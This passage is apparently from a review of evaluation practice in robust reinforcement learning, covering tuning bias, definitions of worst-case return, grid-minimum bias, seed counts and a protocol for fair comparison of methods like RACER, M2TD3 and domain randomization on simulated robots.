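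The rule for choosing the final policy should also be the same for every method. Chen and colleagues test the last policy from each run, except for RFQI, where they test the best one. Choosing the best of many checkpoints helps unstable methods most, because their returns fluctuate more. *UACER* measures this instability as the percentage drop in performance from one point in training to the next.

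### The base learner

The base learner can matter as much as the robust method. In a side experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues replaced TRPO with REINFORCE but kept ε at 1 and the training environments the same, and performance was significantly worse.

Using the same learner for every method removes differences between learners as a source of error, but that learner may still suit one method better than another, as TD3 suits M2TD3 better than EPOpt. Testing each method on at least two learners is therefore more informative, as Packer and colleagues did with EPOpt. In their preliminary experiments, TRPO performed similarly to PPO, and two relatives of A2C performed similarly to A2C, so one learner from each family may be enough.

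### Tuning on the quantity that the paper reports

Suppose a low learning rate produces policies with an average return of 2,800 and a minimum of 1,500, and a high one produces an average of 3,000 and a minimum of 500. An experimenter who tunes by average return chooses the high rate. If the paper then reports the minimum, the method looks much less robust than it would have with the low rate.

Training returns are an especially poor guide in adversarial training. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high return may only reflect a weak adversary and a low return a weak agent, so they tuned on validation environments instead. On Hopper and the half-cheetah, they tried six combinations of settings. They trained each combination only once, so luck influenced the choice, and the seed they used for tuning was also one of the ten final seeds.

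When five equally good settings are tested, the best of the five scores will on average be about 1.16 standard errors above the true value. Wu and colleagues tested five strengths of RACER's critic penalty, including zero, and the standard error on the walker was about 23 points. Even if the penalty did nothing, the best of the five would therefore beat the version without a penalty by about 26 points on average, compared with the actual gain of 50. Wu and colleagues chose one strength for all four tasks, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

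The adversary's strength needs as much tuning as the learning rate. A bad value can ruin a method, as can a bad ε in EPOpt or a bad range width in DR. Vinitsky and colleagues limited the adversary to the same strength on all three robots, although the best value may differ between them. A fair search tries the same number of strengths for each method and includes zero, at which an adversarial method reduces to its base learner. Such a search would probably have kept NR-MDP from scoring below plain TD3 in RRLS.

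### Four meanings of "worst case"

The same phrase refers to four different quantities in these experiments:

- Tanabe and colleagues and Zouitine and colleagues use the lowest mean return at any point on a grid of simulator settings.
- Rajeswaran and colleagues use the 10th percentile of test returns as a substitute for the worst case.
- *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* shows percentiles over training runs, each with its own seed.
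- *UACER* and Wu and colleagues use the return against a new adversary, which they train to defeat the finished policy.

A made-up example shows how much these measures can differ. Two methods each produce ten policies, and each policy runs in 20 test environments. Every policy from method X earns 3,000 in 19 environments and 500 in the last one, which is not the default environment. Nine of method Y's policies earn 3,000 everywhere, and the tenth earns 500 everywhere.

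| Measure | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Grid minimum, averaged over policies | 500 | 2,750 |
| 10th percentile over environments, averaged over policies | 3,000 | 2,750 |
| 10th percentile over policies, in the default environment | 3,000 | 500 |

More training runs would not help a designer who uses method X, because every policy has the same weakness. Method Y is unreliable in training, but the designer can test the ten policies and discard the bad one.

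The return against a new adversary depends on how well that adversary learns. The true worst-case return can't be higher than the return against any particular adversary, so a badly trained adversary makes a policy look more robust than it is. The return also depends on what the adversary is allowed to do. On all four of their tasks, Wu and colleagues report a higher return for RACER in their worst-case test than on average under changed dynamics (499 versus 301 on cart-pole balancing). A worst case can't be better than the average over the same uncertainty set, so the two tests must cover different sets. In the worst-case test, the adversary can push the pole with a force of at most 0.005, which barely disturbs it, while the other test changes the system's physical properties.

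"Worst case" can also refer to regret. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) compare agents by their worst-case regret in decision problems without states.

Even two grid minimums can differ, depending on whether the experimenters average before or after taking the minimum. Suppose one policy earns 500 with a heavy torso and 3,000 with a light one, and another policy does the reverse. Each policy's minimum is 500, so the average minimum is 500. Averaging their returns in each environment first gives 1,750 for both torsos, so the minimum becomes 1,750 and no longer reflects either policy's low score. Tanabe and colleagues find each policy's minimum before averaging, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues average over seeds first.

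### Why a grid minimum comes out too low

The earlier example of a policy that is equally good in every RRLS environment extends to grids of any size. Suppose its true mean return is 3,000 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 500 between episodes. An experimenter who runs m episodes at each grid point and picks the lowest mean gets this result on average:

reported minimum = 3000 − c·500/√m,

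where 500/√m is the standard error at each point and c is about 1.54 for 10 grid points, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. These values assume that the errors are independent and bell-shaped.

| Episodes per point | 10 points | 100 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,656 | 2,439 | 2,275 |
| 30 | 2,860 | 2,771 | 2,704 |

The bias grows with the number of uncertain parameters. With 30 episodes per parameter setting, going from one parameter to three lowers the reported minimum by 156 points, even if the two extra parameters have no effect on the robot. Running more seeds does not correct this, because the minimum is too low for every policy.

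This bias penalizes policies with variable returns. A steadier policy that averages only 2,900 in every environment, with a standard deviation of 100, is worse than the policy above. Yet on 1,000 points with 5 episodes each, the steadier policy scores 2,755 and the better one 2,275. With 30 episodes per point, the scores are 2,841 and 2,704, so the order is still wrong. It takes about 170 episodes per point for the better policy to come out ahead on average. Steadiness is valuable, but a paper should report it separately.

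Falls make the bias larger. Suppose a hopper falls in 10% of episodes whatever its mass and friction, and earns 500 when it falls and 3,000 otherwise. Its true mean return is then 2,750 for every combination of mass and friction. If 1,000 combinations are tested for 5 episodes each, the hopper will fall at least three times in about nine of them by chance, and the reported minimum will be about 1,300 on average. A reader would wrongly conclude that some combination makes the hopper fall most of the time.

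The remedy is to find the worst point with one set of episodes and measure the return there with a separate set. In the bell-shaped example, the new episodes have an expected mean of 3,000, because the bad luck that made this point look the worst does not carry over to them.

The corrected estimate can be too high if the original search picked the wrong point. Suppose the policy earns 3,000 at 999 points and 2,800 at one. Five episodes per point would identify the worst point only about 1% of the time. If the policy earned 2,000 at that point, five episodes would identify it nearly 90% of the time. A small first sample is therefore enough to find severe failures but not mild ones.

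CVaR has a smaller bias. In the same example, the average of the 100 lowest means is 2,608 with 5 episodes per point and 2,840 with 30. Running new episodes at those 100 points corrects the bias in the same way.

### Seeds and confidence intervals

A test with 30 episodes at each of 1,000 points produces 30,000 returns per policy, but a method with ten training runs has only ten independent results. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues (2021) argued that single figures such as the mean can mislead when there are few runs. They proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, and performance profiles, which show the share of runs that exceed each score.

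The interquartile mean can hide failures, so it needs care in robustness research. If two of eight runs earn 500 and the other six earn 3,000, the interquartile mean is 3,000, while the ordinary mean is 2,375. A performance profile would show that a quarter of the runs failed. For safety-critical tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends reporting worst-case and tail measures such as CVaR.

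Confidence intervals should account for the number of seeds. A common formula for a 95% interval, used in the textbook's sample code, is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With five seeds, this interval contains the true mean only about 88% of the time, even if the scores are normally distributed. A 95% interval needs 4.30 standard errors on each side with three seeds, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten.

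The number of seeds also limits which differences an experiment can detect. On the RRLS walker, M2TD3's worst-case return is 896 points above DR's. Given the spread between runs, an experiment would need about 24 seeds per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. On the hopper, where the difference is 29 points, it would need more than 400. Nobody is likely to train that many policies, so it is sensible to treat the two methods as about equally good on the hopper.

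Testing all policies on the same starting positions and disturbances reduces noise without adding test episodes. For example, if two policies' returns each have a standard deviation of 500 and a correlation of 0.8 because both do badly from the same starting positions, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 316 instead of 707. The experimenter then needs only a fifth as many test episodes for the same precision. This reduces only the noise in testing, so it does not replace additional training runs.

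*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses such paired tests on tasks with a known optimal solution. On one group of tasks, A2C falls short of the optimum by 2,360 points on average and DDPG by 2,290, but the 95% interval for DDPG is more than three times as wide. In several other combinations of task and algorithm, a few runs are orders of magnitude further from the optimum than the rest. Because the optimum is known, it is also possible to tell whether a low return comes from a bad policy or an impossible environment, which a low return on Hopper does not show.

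### Two comparisons from 2026

Wu and colleagues meet some of these conditions in their tests of RACER. All the protagonists use SAC, and none of the methods trains on the masses and frictions used in the test. But the tests include no domain randomization baseline, so we cannot tell whether randomizing those parameters would have worked better than any adversary. Each player trains on five episodes per iteration for 200 iterations, or 1,000 episodes. If plain SAC follows the same schedule, it gets half as much simulation as the two-player methods.

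The tuning also favours RACER, because it alone got a search over its settings, on the same score that the paper reports.

Chen and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison in the part of RobustRLlib that uses Nvidia's simulator Isaac Lab. Five methods share one base learner and the same number of training steps on each task. But DR and two other methods train with randomized dynamics, while plain PPO and a robust method called RAMU-PPO train only in the nominal environment. If DR beats RAMU-PPO, the reason may be the training environments rather than the algorithm. Comparisons among the three methods with randomized training are fairer. Each policy runs for 128 episodes per test condition, which measures that policy's performance precisely, but each method has only three training runs.

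### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following protocol would remove most of these problems for a robot like Hopper with three uncertain parameters.

1. Before training, choose the uncertainty set, the main measure and separate grids for validation and testing. Add one test parameter that no method varies in training.
2. Compare the robust method with the plain learner, DR and random disturbances of the same size as the adversary's. Use the same base learner and code for all of them, and repeat the comparison on a second learner if possible.
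3. Give every method the same number of simulated steps, including those that train an adversary. Save policies at a quarter, half and all of the budget, and report the number of updates and the computing time.
4. Try 20 settings per method with three seeds each. Include the adversary's strength, ε or the width of the DR range, and choose the setting by the main measure on the validation grid.
5. Train 20 new policies per method with the chosen setting, using new seeds, and test the last policy of each run.
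6. Run 5 episodes at each of 1,000 test points, with the same starting positions for every policy. Run 50 new episodes at each of the 100 lowest points and report their mean as the CVaR at 10%. Then run 500 new episodes at the lowest of those 100 points and report their mean as the minimum.
7. Train at least three new adversaries against every policy, including those from the plain learner. Choose the most harmful one, and measure the return against it in new episodes.
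8. Report the average, the CVaR, the minimum and the return against the new adversary separately, with a result for every seed and a 95% interval for each difference between methods.

Step 6 takes 10,500 episodes per policy, about a third of the 30,000 in the three-parameter tests of Tanabe and colleagues. If returns have a standard deviation of 500, it would almost always detect a single point where the return is 1,000 below the rest, and would detect one 500 below about 83% of the time.

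The training is affordable, at least for small simulated robots. Vinitsky and colleagues put the cost of tuning and training five methods on three robots at about $180 of rented computing time, with six settings and ten final seeds per method. At the same prices, this protocol's tuning runs and final seeds would cost about $940.
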